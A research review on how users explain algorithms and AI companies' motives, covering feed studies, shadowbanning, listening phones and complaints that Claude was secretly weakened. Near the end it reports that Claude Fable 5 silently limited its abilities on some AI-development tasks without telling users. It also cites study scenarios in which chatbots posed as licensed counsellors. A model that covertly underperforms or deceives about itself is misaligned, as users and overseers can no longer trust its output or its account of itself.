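Only 126 tweets accused Twitter of greed. Just under a quarter of the hand-classified tweets contained a folk theory of the algorithm. A third of those theories were simply that the algorithm would affect the timeline somehow, and 11.5% were that it would show people whatever Twitter wanted them to see. Of the tweets that both accused Twitter of greed and contained a theory, about 69% contained the latter theory.

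The threatened change produced anger much more readily than theories of motive. The 1.5% probably underestimates how many protesters thought money was behind the plan, because tweets were short and people often leave out what they think everybody knows. The researchers also couldn't tell whether theories shaped the reactions or angry users came up with them afterwards to justify what they felt. The protesters had chosen to join in, so they may not have been typical of Twitter's users.

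People don't always blame the company when a feed violates their expectations. *The Illusion of Control* describes an interview study and an online study of feeds with control settings, some of which worked and some of which acted at random. People were more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't behave as they expected, they often took responsibility themselves, even if the settings were random.

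Whom people blame may depend on which causes they know about. Facebook users who didn't know about the filter blamed their friends or their own scrolling, and people who could adjust their settings blamed the settings they had chosen. The Twitter protesters had a news story that named the company and described its supposed plan. These studies weren't designed to test this explanation, but if it is right, news coverage of an AI company could lead people who are vaguely disappointed with a chatbot to suspect the company. People who haven't read such coverage might conclude instead that they had asked the question badly.

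### Metaphors for the company

When interviewers ask how a feed works, people mostly talk about likes, comments and settings. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked for metaphors instead, which revealed beliefs about the company as well as the mechanism. People can offer a metaphor without technical knowledge, and it usually expresses an attitude. Someone who calls a feed a spy, for example, believes that it gathers information and dislikes that it does. DeVito describes the work as focused less on mechanism and more on affect (how people feel about the system).

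French and Hancock ran three surveys about Facebook's News Feed and Twitter. In the first, with 3,375 participants, they used a new method to draw out the metaphors by which people understood the two systems. In the second, with 1,547, they used factor analysis to combine the metaphors into a smaller number of folk theories. In this statistical technique, metaphors that the same people tend to accept are grouped together as signs of a single underlying belief. In the third, with 1,597, they repeated the factor analysis and examined the meanings that people attached to each theory.

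French and Hancock found four main theories for both platforms, which they named the rational assistant, the transparent platform, the unwanted observer and the corporate black box. The first two names suggest a helpful or open product, while the other two suggest an outside party that watches the user or keeps its workings secret. Suspicion was thus one of several ways people saw these companies' products, and in large surveys it appeared alongside much friendlier views.

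Two people can hold different theories from this list and agree entirely about how the feed works. Both may believe that Facebook records what they click and uses it to choose posts, but one sees this as a good assistant remembering their preferences and the other as a stranger looking over their shoulder. Explaining the algorithm would not necessarily reassure the second person, because they already understand how it works and object to it.

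The unwanted observer resembles the data theory of AI companies, and the corporate black box resembles the complaint that outsiders can't inspect the models. Neither is a full theory of motive. A person can find an observer unwelcome without deciding whether it is watching to sell advertisements or to improve the service, and can think a company is secretive without knowing what it has to hide.

These are the largest samples in the early research on feeds, and the pattern appeared again in a further survey, so it is less likely to be a fluke. But a factor is a pattern in the answers, so it doesn't show how many people hold the belief. The same person may see a feed as an assistant at one time and an observer at another. The researchers also had to name the factors themselves, and few users would come up with an academic phrase like "corporate black box".

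The surveys would need some changes if they were repeated for AI companies. The companies sell their chatbots as assistants, so a respondent who chose that metaphor might only be repeating the advertising. Asking about the company and the chatbot separately would also help, since a person may find Claude helpful but think of Anthropic as a black box.

### When people predict an algorithm correctly

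The interviewers couldn't check whether participants' theories were right, because the platforms kept their algorithms secret. To avoid this problem, Popowski and colleagues built 25 algorithms of their own for their January 2026 experiment with 1,250 US participants. They registered their hypothesis and methods in advance. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one assigned algorithm, with no explanation. Participants practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, learning each time whether they were right. They then took a test without feedback, on which random guessing would score 50%.

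The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm met all three of their conditions: a familiar idea, a single idea, and a match with how the person would apply it. Ranking by number of likes meets all three, as does a complex machine-learning model that ranks posts by how toxic they are. Ranking by the share of punctuation marks that are commas is also simple, but few people would think of it. A formula that divides a mixture of likes and retweets by views combines too many ideas, and a ranking by likes with random errors added doesn't match how a person would apply the idea.

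Participants averaged 85% on the algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest. They scored higher on the hardest algorithm in the first group (79.6%) than on the easiest in the second (61.6%). Meeting one or two of the conditions made no statistically detectable difference.

Of the participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, such as likes and replies, 44% still believed that it played a part. They probably already held this theory before the study, since engagement is the usual explanation for what appears in a feed. Profit is probably the motive that comes to mind most easily when people think about a company. If people reason about companies as they do about feeds, many will attribute a decision to profit whether or not profit explains it.

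Successful predictions didn't prove a theory right either. One woman scored 87% by assuming that posts with fewer words ranked higher, when her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. About 8% of all participants scored at least 80% with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm, because the factor they picked was correlated with the true one. A critic who correctly predicts an AI company's next announcement may likewise have the wrong explanation for it.

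The experiment also suggests why vague theories last. More than 50 participants described adding factors to their theory after the practice questions proved it wrong. They rarely explained how the factors worked together, so the new theory was harder to refute but not much use for prediction. Popowski and colleagues see a similar weakness in the belief, familiar from the Twitter protest, that an algorithm shows users what the platform wants them to see. The belief is simple and can explain almost any post after the fact, but it gives little guidance about which post will come next. Similarly, the belief that an AI company does whatever makes it money can explain almost any decision the company makes.

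Popowski and colleagues ran the experiment in a single session, with algorithms that stayed fixed and treated every user alike. Real feeds change and adapt to each person, and people form theories about them over months. Longer experience could improve those theories or just make people more attached to their first ones.

### From feeds to AI companies

How researchers ask affects which theories they find. The interviews produced detailed accounts of how feeds work, but DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz found nothing so detailed in unprompted tweets. Some participants may have put together a theory on the spot because a researcher asked for one. *The Algorithm and the User*, a proposal for a panel of researchers, describes the approach as new and its methods and interpretation as "up for debate".

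Most of the questions were also about how the feeds work. A participant who receives a card marked "location" or "likes" will talk about that topic. The Instagram user who mentioned money did so without a card about company profits. The absence of motives from the ten Facebook theories may therefore reflect the questions more than participants' beliefs. To find out how common theories about motives are, researchers would have to ask why the company acts as it does, without suggesting an answer.

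FeedVis could reveal Facebook's choices because a complete set of friends' posts existed for comparison. A chatbot composes each answer afresh, so researchers have no unfiltered version to show users. If an AI company changes its model, users can compare the new answers only with their old conversations, and even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently.

A feed's failures are also easy to miss, because a user has to notice that a post isn't there. A chatbot's users see its bad answers directly, so they may experience more expectation violations than Facebook's users did. A Facebook user who missed a friend's posts could also suspect the friend of drifting away, while a ChatGPT user who gets a bad answer can blame only the question, the model or OpenAI.

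## Platform denials, lasting suspicion and resignation

Companies often respond to a folk theory by denying it, but in two long disputes the suspicion outlasted the denials. Social media users believe that platforms secretly hide their posts, and they turned out to be largely right about the practice. People also believe that their phones record conversations to target advertisements, though good evidence for this has never appeared.

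### Denying shadowbanning

"Shadowbanning" is users' term for a platform hiding or demoting someone's posts without telling them. For *Critical Algorithmic Literacy*, Cotter (2020) interviewed Instagram influencers, who depend on new people finding their posts. About half believed that shadowbanning was real. One of them, Emily, noticed that her posts suddenly got almost no response, although she was using the same few hashtags as before. She searched those hashtags from a second account, and much of the time her posts weren't there.

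Instagram denied the practice in 2018, and that settled the question for many influencers. Lacey, who worked at a social marketing company, had thought Instagram was punishing people for repeating hashtags, but she dropped the idea after the denial. She and others reasoned that Instagram knew more about its own algorithms than they ever would.

That is a sensible reason to defer to a company, but the denial gave Lacey no other explanation for what she had seen. Cotter calls this "black box gaslighting". Her later article, *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, describes it as platforms using their apparent authority over their algorithms to undermine users' confidence in what they know. The word "gaslighting" suggests deliberate manipulation, but Cotter accepts that nobody outside Instagram can be sure what the company intended.

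Other influencers trusted Instagram less after the denial and relied more on each other. "I wish Instagram would just be honest about this," one wrote. Both groups probably reacted too strongly. A platform would be likely to deny hiding posts whether or not it hid them, so a bare denial is weak evidence either way.

Platforms and users also meant different things by "shadowbanning". According to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?*, platforms usually deny shadowbanning in its original sense from 2001, while most admit to reducing the visibility of some posts. Instagram restricted certain hashtags, including #sunbathing and #snowstorm, so that searches showed only top posts. Someone whose post vanished from such a search would call that a shadowban. When Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, repeated that "shadowbanning is not a thing", he added that nobody is guaranteed a place on the Explore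 page, where users find new accounts. Cotter agrees that nobody is guaranteed a place but considers this beside the point, because it doesn't rule out demotion.

An AI company could cause the same confusion. If users complain that a chatbot has got worse, the company may truthfully answer that it hasn't changed the model, even though it has changed the system prompt or the safety filters. Users who later discover that change will probably remember the answer as a lie.

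### How creators pool what they see

A single user can't easily tell a hidden post from an unpopular one, so creators ask each other about their views. For *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) followed British beauty vloggers for three years and interviewed ten of them, along with nine people in the surrounding industry. When a vlogger's views fell, she would message others to ask whether they were having a terrible week too. If only her views had fallen, the video was probably the cause, but if everyone's had, YouTube had more likely changed something.

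In 2018, many creators suspected that YouTube had stopped showing subscribers every new video from the channels they followed. Some vloggers asked their audiences for evidence. The American vlogger Rachel Levin asked fans to tweet pictures of their subscription boxes and received 41 images, many of them irrelevant. Bishop found evidence of the suspected change in the images, although YouTube hadn't confirmed it. Carly Rowena later ran an Instagram poll asking whether her latest video had reached people's subscription boxes. One well-known vlogger complained that YouTube kept denying such changes even when creators sent screenshots.

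Pooling evidence across channels helps rule out one person's bad luck, but it isn't a controlled experiment. People with a problem are more likely to respond, and a school holiday could lower everyone's views in the same week. Pooling is even less useful for working out motives. Grace Victory, a mixed-race vlogger, argued that YouTube's algorithms promote white creators, and Bishop cites research on algorithmic bias that makes this plausible. Comparing channels could reveal such a pattern, but not whether anyone at YouTube wanted it.

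Not everyone has access to this knowledge either. Successful vloggers had closed groups, and the Internet Creators Guild charged $75 to $500 a year for a membership that included a log of suspected changes. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes others who sell their theories. People who make a living this way have little reason to want the algorithms explained. Cotter gives the example of an Instagram teacher who said she had signed a non-disclosure agreement and then released what she could share a little at a time, partly through her mailing list.

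*Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes* (2025) found that small YouTubers on Reddit often spoke of the algorithm as if it were a person, and that other members objected and told them to focus on the quality of their videos.

### What the platforms admitted

Platforms have since acknowledged much of what users suspected. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, identifies YouTube and Facebook as the most open about reducing the visibility of posts, under what they call "borderline content" policies. Instagram apologised to pole dancers in 2019 for demoting their hashtags and described the demotion as an error. In 2023 it introduced Account Status, a settings page where users can check whether Instagram has stopped recommending their posts to non-followers.

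The admission did little to restore trust among those it affected most. Carolina Are (2026), in *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency*, surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing on Instagram:

| Did it improve their experience? | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices in Account Status | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Being able to appeal | 72% | 22% | 6% |

Most were glad to finally know, but they found the reasons vague. Some waited weeks for an appeal, and then Instagram flagged the same videos again. One wrote that it was painful to learn that "all of our hypotheses were correct and we were just being gaslit".

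The Facebook users in the FeedVis study often calmed down, but they had found harmless posts by other people, whereas the pole dancers found penalties on their own work after years of denials. The two groups differ in too many ways to show that the denials explain their different reactions. The pole dancers may also have been angrier than most, because Are recruited them through a polewear brand and her own followers, and she is a pole dancer whose posts Instagram has demoted.

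Instagram's Account Status feature confirmed a theory about how Instagram works, that it limits the reach of some accounts. It didn't confirm that these limits caused every fall in views, or any theory about why Instagram imposes them. Some participants blamed religion or contempt for pole dancers. Carolina Are also points to advertisers, conservative pressure groups and a 2018 US law that made websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking. A company might hide the same videos because it feared lawsuits or because it disapproved of them.

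Complaints about denials go beyond shadowbanning and Instagram. *Platform gaslighting* (Divon, Are and Briggs, 2025) drew on 36 sets of interview data about Meta (Instagram's owner) and TikTok. Jewish creators who fight antisemitism, Palestinian human rights advocates and sex-positive creators all described company answers that contradicted their experience.

### The belief that phones listen

Many people have talked about a product and then seen an advertisement for it. *Conversation-Related Advertising and Electronic Eavesdropping* surveyed 300 people in the United States and 293 each in the Netherlands and Poland about such advertisements. Briefly's *Your phone isn't eavesdropping. The reality is stranger* reports that between half and two-thirds of respondents thought eavesdropping was a plausible explanation. In India, 67% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the polling platform LocalCircles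 had noticed advertisements about things they had only spoken of, according to The Hans India's *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads*, though this figure does not show how many believed their phones had listened.

The best-known test of the belief is *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), a study from Northeastern University. The researchers collected 17,260 Android apps and examined their code for signs that they could use the camera or microphone or capture the screen. They then ran 9,100 of the apps, mainly those that looked able to leak recordings. Software pressed buttons at random in each app for up to 16 minutes while the researchers intercepted everything the app sent over the internet and searched it for sound, pictures and video.

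The researchers found no app sending out audio, but they found 21 cases of apps transmitting images or video and classed 12 of them as leaks. The delivery app GoPuff recorded the user's screen from the moment the app opened and sent the video to an analytics company. It needed no special permission to do this. Several photo-editing apps uploaded users' pictures without making this clear.

The test could not exclude every kind of listening. An app might turn speech into text on the phone and send only the text, as two voice assistants in the study did, and a search for sound files would miss it. The researchers could have missed recordings that an app disguised or encrypted itself, and they didn't examine what apps do in the background. The test pressed buttons at random, which rarely gets past a login screen. The researchers tested no iPhones and, because they were studying apps, didn't check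 whether the phone's operating system listens. Even Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, called the belief "probably a rational fear" in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018).

Still, the study makes widespread recording by ordinary Android apps unlikely. *No, Your iPhone Isn't Listening to You* calls the study definitive and not yet superseded, and finds no credible evidence of secret recording for advertisements. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle allegations that its voice assistant had eavesdropped on users and shared conversations with advertisers, but the settlement doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

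One strange piece of evidence came from Cox Media Group, a US media company that offered advertisers a service called "Active Listening" and announced in a blog post that "it is legal for phones and devices to listen to you". After journalists asked about it, the company deleted the post and said no eavesdropping was involved, as Kaspersky's *Are your TV, smartphone, and smart speakers eavesdropping on you?* recounts. Willison (2026) notes that Cox and two other firms later agreed to pay nearly $1 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that they had deceived customers about the service.

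Cox seems to have advertised an alarming ability it didn't have, because some customers would pay for it. This is a useful precedent for the theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising, since it shows that a company's frightening account of its own product isn't necessarily an honest admission. The comparison is limited, though, because Cox was selling the frightening ability itself, while few people buy a chatbot because it might cause a catastrophe.

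### Why accurate advertising keeps the belief alive

Advertisers can seem to have overheard a conversation without recording it. Suppose two friends discuss tents over dinner and one of them searches for tents that night. Science in Poland's *i-Spy! Tech giants may not spy on us, but others do* explains that an advertising network can use location data to work out who has spent time together and show both friends the same advertisements. The second friend, who never searched for a tent, sees the advertisement and suspects that her phone was listening. She may also have ignored tent advertisements for weeks and noticed this one only because of the dinner.

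An accurate advertisement is therefore likely whether or not the phone is listening, so it is weak evidence of listening, though it seems strong to someone who doesn't know about the location data. *My phone must be listening*, by Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues, found that people who saw such advertisements more often were more likely to believe in eavesdropping. The survey took place at a single point in time, so the belief may also have made people notice more of these advertisements.

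When a company denies listening through phone microphones, it doesn't explain why a user saw a particular advertisement. An expert quoted in *No, Your iPhone Isn't Listening to You* calls the reality "far more sinister than a hot mic". People who believe their phones are listening are probably wrong about how the system works, but they are right that companies gather personal information to sell advertisements. A company can correct the belief about microphones without resolving the complaint about data collection.

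### Resignation

Many people who believe that a company is spying on them go on using its product. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that such people are resigned rather than indifferent. They want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider resignation a rational response when resistance seems useless, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the feeling of helplessness. The deleted Cox post describes one such practice, claiming that people often agree to Active Listening in the fine print of a long document when they download or update an app.

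A survey has to ask two questions to detect resignation, because with only one, resignation can look like consent. In 2015, Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy asked Americans whether they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and whether they had come to accept that they had little. They classed the 58% who agreed with both as resigned. MediaPost's *Americans Aren't Shocked By Targeted Ads, 88% Expect Them* (2026) tells media buyers that their audience is "not running for the hills", but people can expect targeted ads and still hate them.

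In 2016, Christian Hoffmann, Christoph Lutz and Giulia Ranzini named a related attitude "privacy cynicism", based partly on qualitative research with German internet users. It combines mistrust of how online services handle personal data with uncertainty and powerlessness, so that protecting oneself seems futile. This is broader than cynicism about a company's motives, because a person can distrust those motives and still feel able to fight the company. Hoffmann and colleagues see privacy cynicism as a way of coping that lets people use services they worry about.

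Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick heard something similar that year in focus groups with young American adults. Participants understood the risks and took some precautions, but felt that they lost control of information once they had shared it. They blamed this partly on companies' obscure practices and partly on other people, since a friend can post a photograph that someone has kept private.

The friend's photograph complicates Draper and Turow's argument, because some helplessness comes from what other people share. Companies clearly benefit from resignation, but that doesn't show they set out to produce it. A lawyer may write an unreadable privacy policy simply to protect the firm. The argument that corporate practices encourage resignation, even unintentionally, is stronger. Researchers could test it by giving some users a simple control that works and seeing whether they use it.

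### When people resist

People are more likely to try workarounds when they have something to change and can see the result, as creators do. The pole dancers archived flagged videos, rewrote their profiles and removed the word "pole", and some stopped making work they enjoyed. One of Bishop's vloggers, who mostly talks about books, sometimes makes videos in the style of the beauty channels because they get about five times as many views. Other people have cruder options, such as withholding personal details. In a survey of 1,000 US consumers by the privacy company Cloaked, 42% trusted none of 15 major institutions with their phone data, and PPC Land's *Phone number distrust blocks 43% of Americans, Cloaked finds* (2026) describes how they keep their numbers from shops and dating apps.

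A wrong theory about how companies collect data can leave people feeling helpless when their attempts to protect themselves fail. Someone who blocks an app's access to the microphone will still see uncannily accurate advertisements, because the information comes from elsewhere. They may conclude that the company ignores the setting and that trying anything else is pointless.

Protest depends more on having many people and a clear target. The pole dancers were a recognisable group with a shared loss, and they could name the hashtags that Instagram had demoted. Their protests won an apology, but many still found themselves hidden years later. People who suspect that their phones are listening have no single decision to protest against and no obvious group to join.

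Demands for law make the most sense when individuals can't solve the problem themselves. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people subject to power have a right to an explanation. Users who don't know that a platform has penalised them can't change what they post or challenge a mistake. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give users reasons when they demote posts for breaking the rules. Suing without such a law is harder. Cotter describes four Black YouTubers who sued in 2020, alleging that YouTube's algorithms discriminated against them. YouTube denied it, and the plaintiffs had to convince a court about a system they couldn't inspect.

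These responses can overlap. Some of the pole dancers appealed, changed their posts and thought about leaving at the same time. A customer who is resigned to a practice may also support a law against it, since a law doesn't depend on one person's resistance.

Users of AI products may have less reason to be resigned, because leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving Instagram, where creators would lose their audience. Switching makes sense if a chatbot seems to have got worse or collects too much data, but it doesn't help people who think a company is building something dangerous, since they would be exposed to the danger whether or not they were customers.

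## How chatbot users explain what AI companies do

Chatbot users write a lot about the products online, and researchers have begun to collect and classify what they write. Others have asked people whom they blame when a chatbot misbehaves, or what they would tell the heads of AI companies. This evidence is more directly relevant than the research on feeds because it is about AI companies themselves, but few of the researchers set out to study what people believe about the companies' motives.

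### Trust and distrust on Reddit

For *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) gathered the largest collection, 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 Reddit forums. The posts were written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025, and nearly half came from one forum about ChatGPT.

Paid annotators, five per post, labeled 2,690 of the posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts that passed their quality checks and on which at least three annotators agreed. They used part of this set to compare language models at the same task, then had the best one, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, label the whole collection. It labeled 31% of posts as trusting, 26% as distrustful, 1% as both and 41% as neither.

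The 26% doesn't measure distrust in AI companies specifically, because the annotators' instructions covered generative AI and "the companies responsible for its development" together. A complaint about ChatGPT's arithmetic would get the same label as an accusation of greed against OpenAI. GPT-5.1's instructions mentioned companies only in a definition of distrust, which may have made it more likely to count criticism of a company than praise.

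Personal experience of using AI was the main reason given in most posts, whether trusting or distrustful. Opinions of the companies came up less often, though more in distrustful posts than in trusting ones. About 88% of the distrustful posts mentioned unreliability, and about 16% suggested that the AI had harmful intent. The second figure is rough, because the models used to classify the posts were much worse at detecting beliefs about intent than complaints about performance. Even so, most of these writers seem to have based their distrust on what the product did rather than on a view of the company. In both posts that Pessianzadeh and colleagues print as examples of distrust, the writer complains that GPT-4 has suddenly got worse.

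Automated labelling can also miss sarcasm, for example by classifying a post that thanks OpenAI for yet another "improvement" as trusting. GPT-5.1 found only 15% of the posts that annotators had labelled as both trusting and distrustful, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of ambivalent and ironic writing. Its accuracy on the full collection is probably lower than in the test, because the test left out posts the annotators disagreed on. Most of the sample also came from posts that two other models agreed were trusting, distrustful or both, which favours clear cases.

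### Whom users blame

A bad answer from a chatbot might be the fault of the company, the model or the person who asked. *The Siren Song of LLMs* reports interviews about this with 34 frequent or occasional chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each read eleven short scenarios based on real incidents, with one manipulative and one neutral reply to the same request. The interviewers asked whether anything felt deceptive, and then who was responsible, without revealing beforehand that one reply was manipulative.

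When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot produced academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. Six participants blamed the user for falling for excessive flattery. People who blamed the company often assumed intent. One thought it had "intentionally" made the model behave this way, though another suspected a "technical issue".

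Most participants may have decided whether to blame the company by whether the behaviour looked designed. A fake licence number looks more like somebody's decision than an invented reference does, which looks like a malfunction. But appearances are a poor guide to what a company intended. Training can produce a chatbot that poses as a counsellor without anyone planning it, and a company can knowingly release a model that invents references because fixing the problem would delay a launch.

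Earlier research on manipulative websites found that people overwhelmingly blamed the business, since someone has to design a misleading button. With chatbots, users spread the blame more widely. That may spare a company some anger, but disclaimers can make people think worse of it. One participant said that a warning about possible errors put the company in a "grey area", and others saw such warnings as an attempt to avoid blame.

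The sample was small and young, and most participants were students or recent graduates. The paper also gives conflicting overall recognition rates. It reports that participants spotted the manipulation 82.9% of the time, but also that they spotted an average of about 7.5 of the 11 cases, which is 68%. Because the interviewers asked about responsibility, the answers don't show how often people would think about the company without being asked.

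### What people would tell the companies' leaders

In April 2026, the polling company YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 US adults what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. The interviewer adapted its follow-up questions to each person's answers and asked at most 12 questions. AI then helped sort the conversations into themes.

Corporate responsibility came up in 32% of the interviews. The theme includes both worries about profit motives and requests for companies to explain what their products can do, so not everyone who raised it was cynical about the companies' motives. The tone was mostly negative, averaging 3.3 out of 10. One woman wanted the companies kept out of regulation because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits." She objected to the profit incentive, which no safety announcement would remove, and did not accuse anyone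 of lying.

Everyday usefulness came up more often, in 63% of interviews, and long-term existential risk came up in 20%. In 1,263 similar interviews in the UK, YouGov found that 27% of people discussed regulation, governance and corporate power. One man compared AI to nuclear weapons and said that nobody would let private companies have those. His argument doesn't depend on the companies' motives, since even a well-meaning company would have too much power. The themes were defined differently in the two countries, so the US figure of 32% and the UK figure of 27% don't show that Americans care more about the companies.

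The opening question was about company leaders, which made participants more likely to talk about companies. Participants had also chosen to chat with an AI interviewer, which people who dislike AI might refuse to do. Unlike a representative poll, these interviews can't be used to estimate how common a view is in the population, but they show participants using the profit motive as an explanation in their own words.

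### The belief that a company has secretly weakened its model

Users of almost every major chatbot have accused its maker of quietly making it worse, usually to save money. They can be right that the answers got worse but wrong about the motive. Anthropic's Claude is the best case for examining these two claims separately, because the company has published technical explanations after two waves of complaints.

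Anthropic had denied an earlier version of the accusation. In response to complaints about Claude 3, Anthropic employee Jason Clinton said that the model was a fixed file that "never changes", loaded onto tens of thousands of identical servers (Willison, 2024). However, a chatbot's answers can get worse even if the model file stays the same.

In August 2025, Claude users began reporting poor or inconsistent answers, and some accused Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. In early September, Anthropic wrote in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), that one bug had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, affecting more requests from 29 August. Another bug had affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September.

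On 17 September, Anthropic gave a fuller account that described three faults in the systems that run the models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that its own checks had missed the problems for too long and credited detailed user reports with helping to find them.

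Users were therefore right that the answers had become worse, and they noticed before Anthropic did. Some may even have come close to guessing the mechanism, since requests were being misrouted. Anthropic was emphatic about its motives, and Willison quotes its statement that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load".

Outsiders couldn't confirm that denial, but the details favour it. A company that switched people to a cheaper model to save money would probably give them fluent but slightly less clever answers, and would have no reason to give them stray characters and broken code, which customers notice at once. If the company were saving money this way, quality should also fall when demand is highest, which users could have tested by sending the same questions at busy and quiet times. The company may also have cut costs, but the bugs are enough to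 explain the worst of what users reported.

The savings theory was still a reasonable guess at the time. A fault that affects a small share of requests gives some users nonsense while others have no problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the trouble at first looked like ordinary variation. Anyone who got several bad answers in a row and then read that others were having no trouble might well suspect that the company was treating some customers worse.

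Reactions to the explanation were mixed. Willison welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliable service had suffered. A developer who had noticed the decline wrote in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), "No, we weren't imagining it." The main complaint, as the title shows, was the delay. A late explanation confirms the problem but doesn't make the company seem any more honest to someone who has spent weeks wondering whether their own work was at fault.

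### Claude Code in 2026

The second wave of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the savings theory was more plausible this time. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes developers who found that Claude ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, found that from late February Claude had read fewer files before changing code. She called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

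Many users concluded that Anthropic was short of computing power and rationing it. They had some circumstantial evidence. Demand had grown very fast, the service had suffered outages, and Anthropic had tightened usage limits at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief made a similar claim in an internal memo, though OpenAI competes with Anthropic and has its own reasons to say so.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden some of Claude's reasoning without reducing it. He also said that Anthropic had lowered the tool's default effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, after users complained that it was using too many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Anthropic had mentioned the change in a list of updates and a pop-up message, but many users thought it had not publicized the change enough.

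On 23 April, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

| Date | What Anthropic did | Its stated aim | What went wrong | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default effort from high to medium | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept clearing it, so Claude forgot why it had done things | 10 April |
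| 16 April | Told Claude to keep its text short | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test | 20 April |

Two of the three problems were accidents. The third, the cut in effort, was deliberate, although Anthropic wrote in the same post that it never intentionally degrades its models. The company knew from its tests that Claude Code was slightly less intelligent at medium effort, but judged the shorter waits to be worth it. A user who had accused Anthropic of secretly and deliberately making Claude Code think less would have been wrong only about the secrecy of that change.

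The motive is harder to settle than in 2025. When the model thinks for less time, customers wait less, their usage allowances last longer and Anthropic has to supply less computing power. One setting produces all three benefits, so the change doesn't show which mattered most to the company. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said demand had "stretched" its infrastructure but insisted that the faults had specific technical causes. Both statements can be true, and the strain on infrastructure makes it more plausible that Anthropic changed the setting to save computing power.

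Anthropic then restored high effort as the default and set its newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, higher still. Both changes use more of the computing power it was supposedly rationing, which is some evidence that rationing was not the main reason for the earlier cut. But customers were cancelling subscriptions by then, so a company that cared only about money might have done the same.

Anthropic also stressed that the problems hadn't affected its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. This offers limited reassurance, because API customers pay for each token, while Claude Code subscribers pay a fixed monthly price for usage up to a limit. A company that wanted to save computing power would therefore have more reason to economise on the subscribers.

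Measurements by outsiders don't settle whether Claude got worse. The security company TrustedSec reported a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against about 30% for OpenAI's models. But two earlier Claude models had done so in 51% and 50% of tasks, so Veracode's figures give little sign of a decline, even though they show that Claude did worse than OpenAI's models.

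Nolan reports that the explanation did little to calm customers or end speculation about computing power. Several users said they felt "gaslit", the word Instagram's creators had used about denials of shadowbanning. In their view, Anthropic had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One appreciated the explanation but didn't trust that the company had fixed everything. Another noted that Anthropic published it on the day OpenAI released a new model, and took the timing as a clue to the company's motive. Anthropic had given more technical detail than most firms would, but its earlier replies had already damaged its credibility with the people most likely to read that detail.

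### When the weakening was real

In June 2026, Anthropic did weaken a model without telling the people using it. Claude Fable 5 came with safeguards that could limit its abilities on some tasks in advanced AI development without showing the user a refusal or warning. The company had described them in the model's long system card. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it backed down. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) records that by 11 June Anthropic had "un-silenced" the safeguards, so that users could tell when they applied.

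The stated motive for the hidden limits was safety, which the usual theory of why companies weaken chatbots doesn't include. A suspicious observer could also explain the limits as a way to hinder competitors by hindering AI research. Saving money doesn't explain them, because they depended on the subject of a request, not on how much computing it needed.

The episode makes Anthropic's next denial harder to believe. Less than two months earlier, the company had written that it never intentionally degrades its models. The episode didn't break its narrower 2025 promise not to reduce quality because of demand, but few customers will remember the difference. They also now know that the company was willing to give some users worse answers without telling them, which had seemed the most far-fetched part of the theory.

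Customers of AI companies other than Anthropic also hold this belief. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) collected a week of Reddit complaints from August 2026, in which users said that Perplexity's answers had become lazy, that some providers had "nerfed" DeepSeek and that they were reaching the limits of OpenAI's Codex much faster. The blog is critical of AI and looked for complaints, and satisfied customers rarely post that their chatbot is as good as before. The collection therefore shows that the belief is widespread across products, but not how many users hold it.

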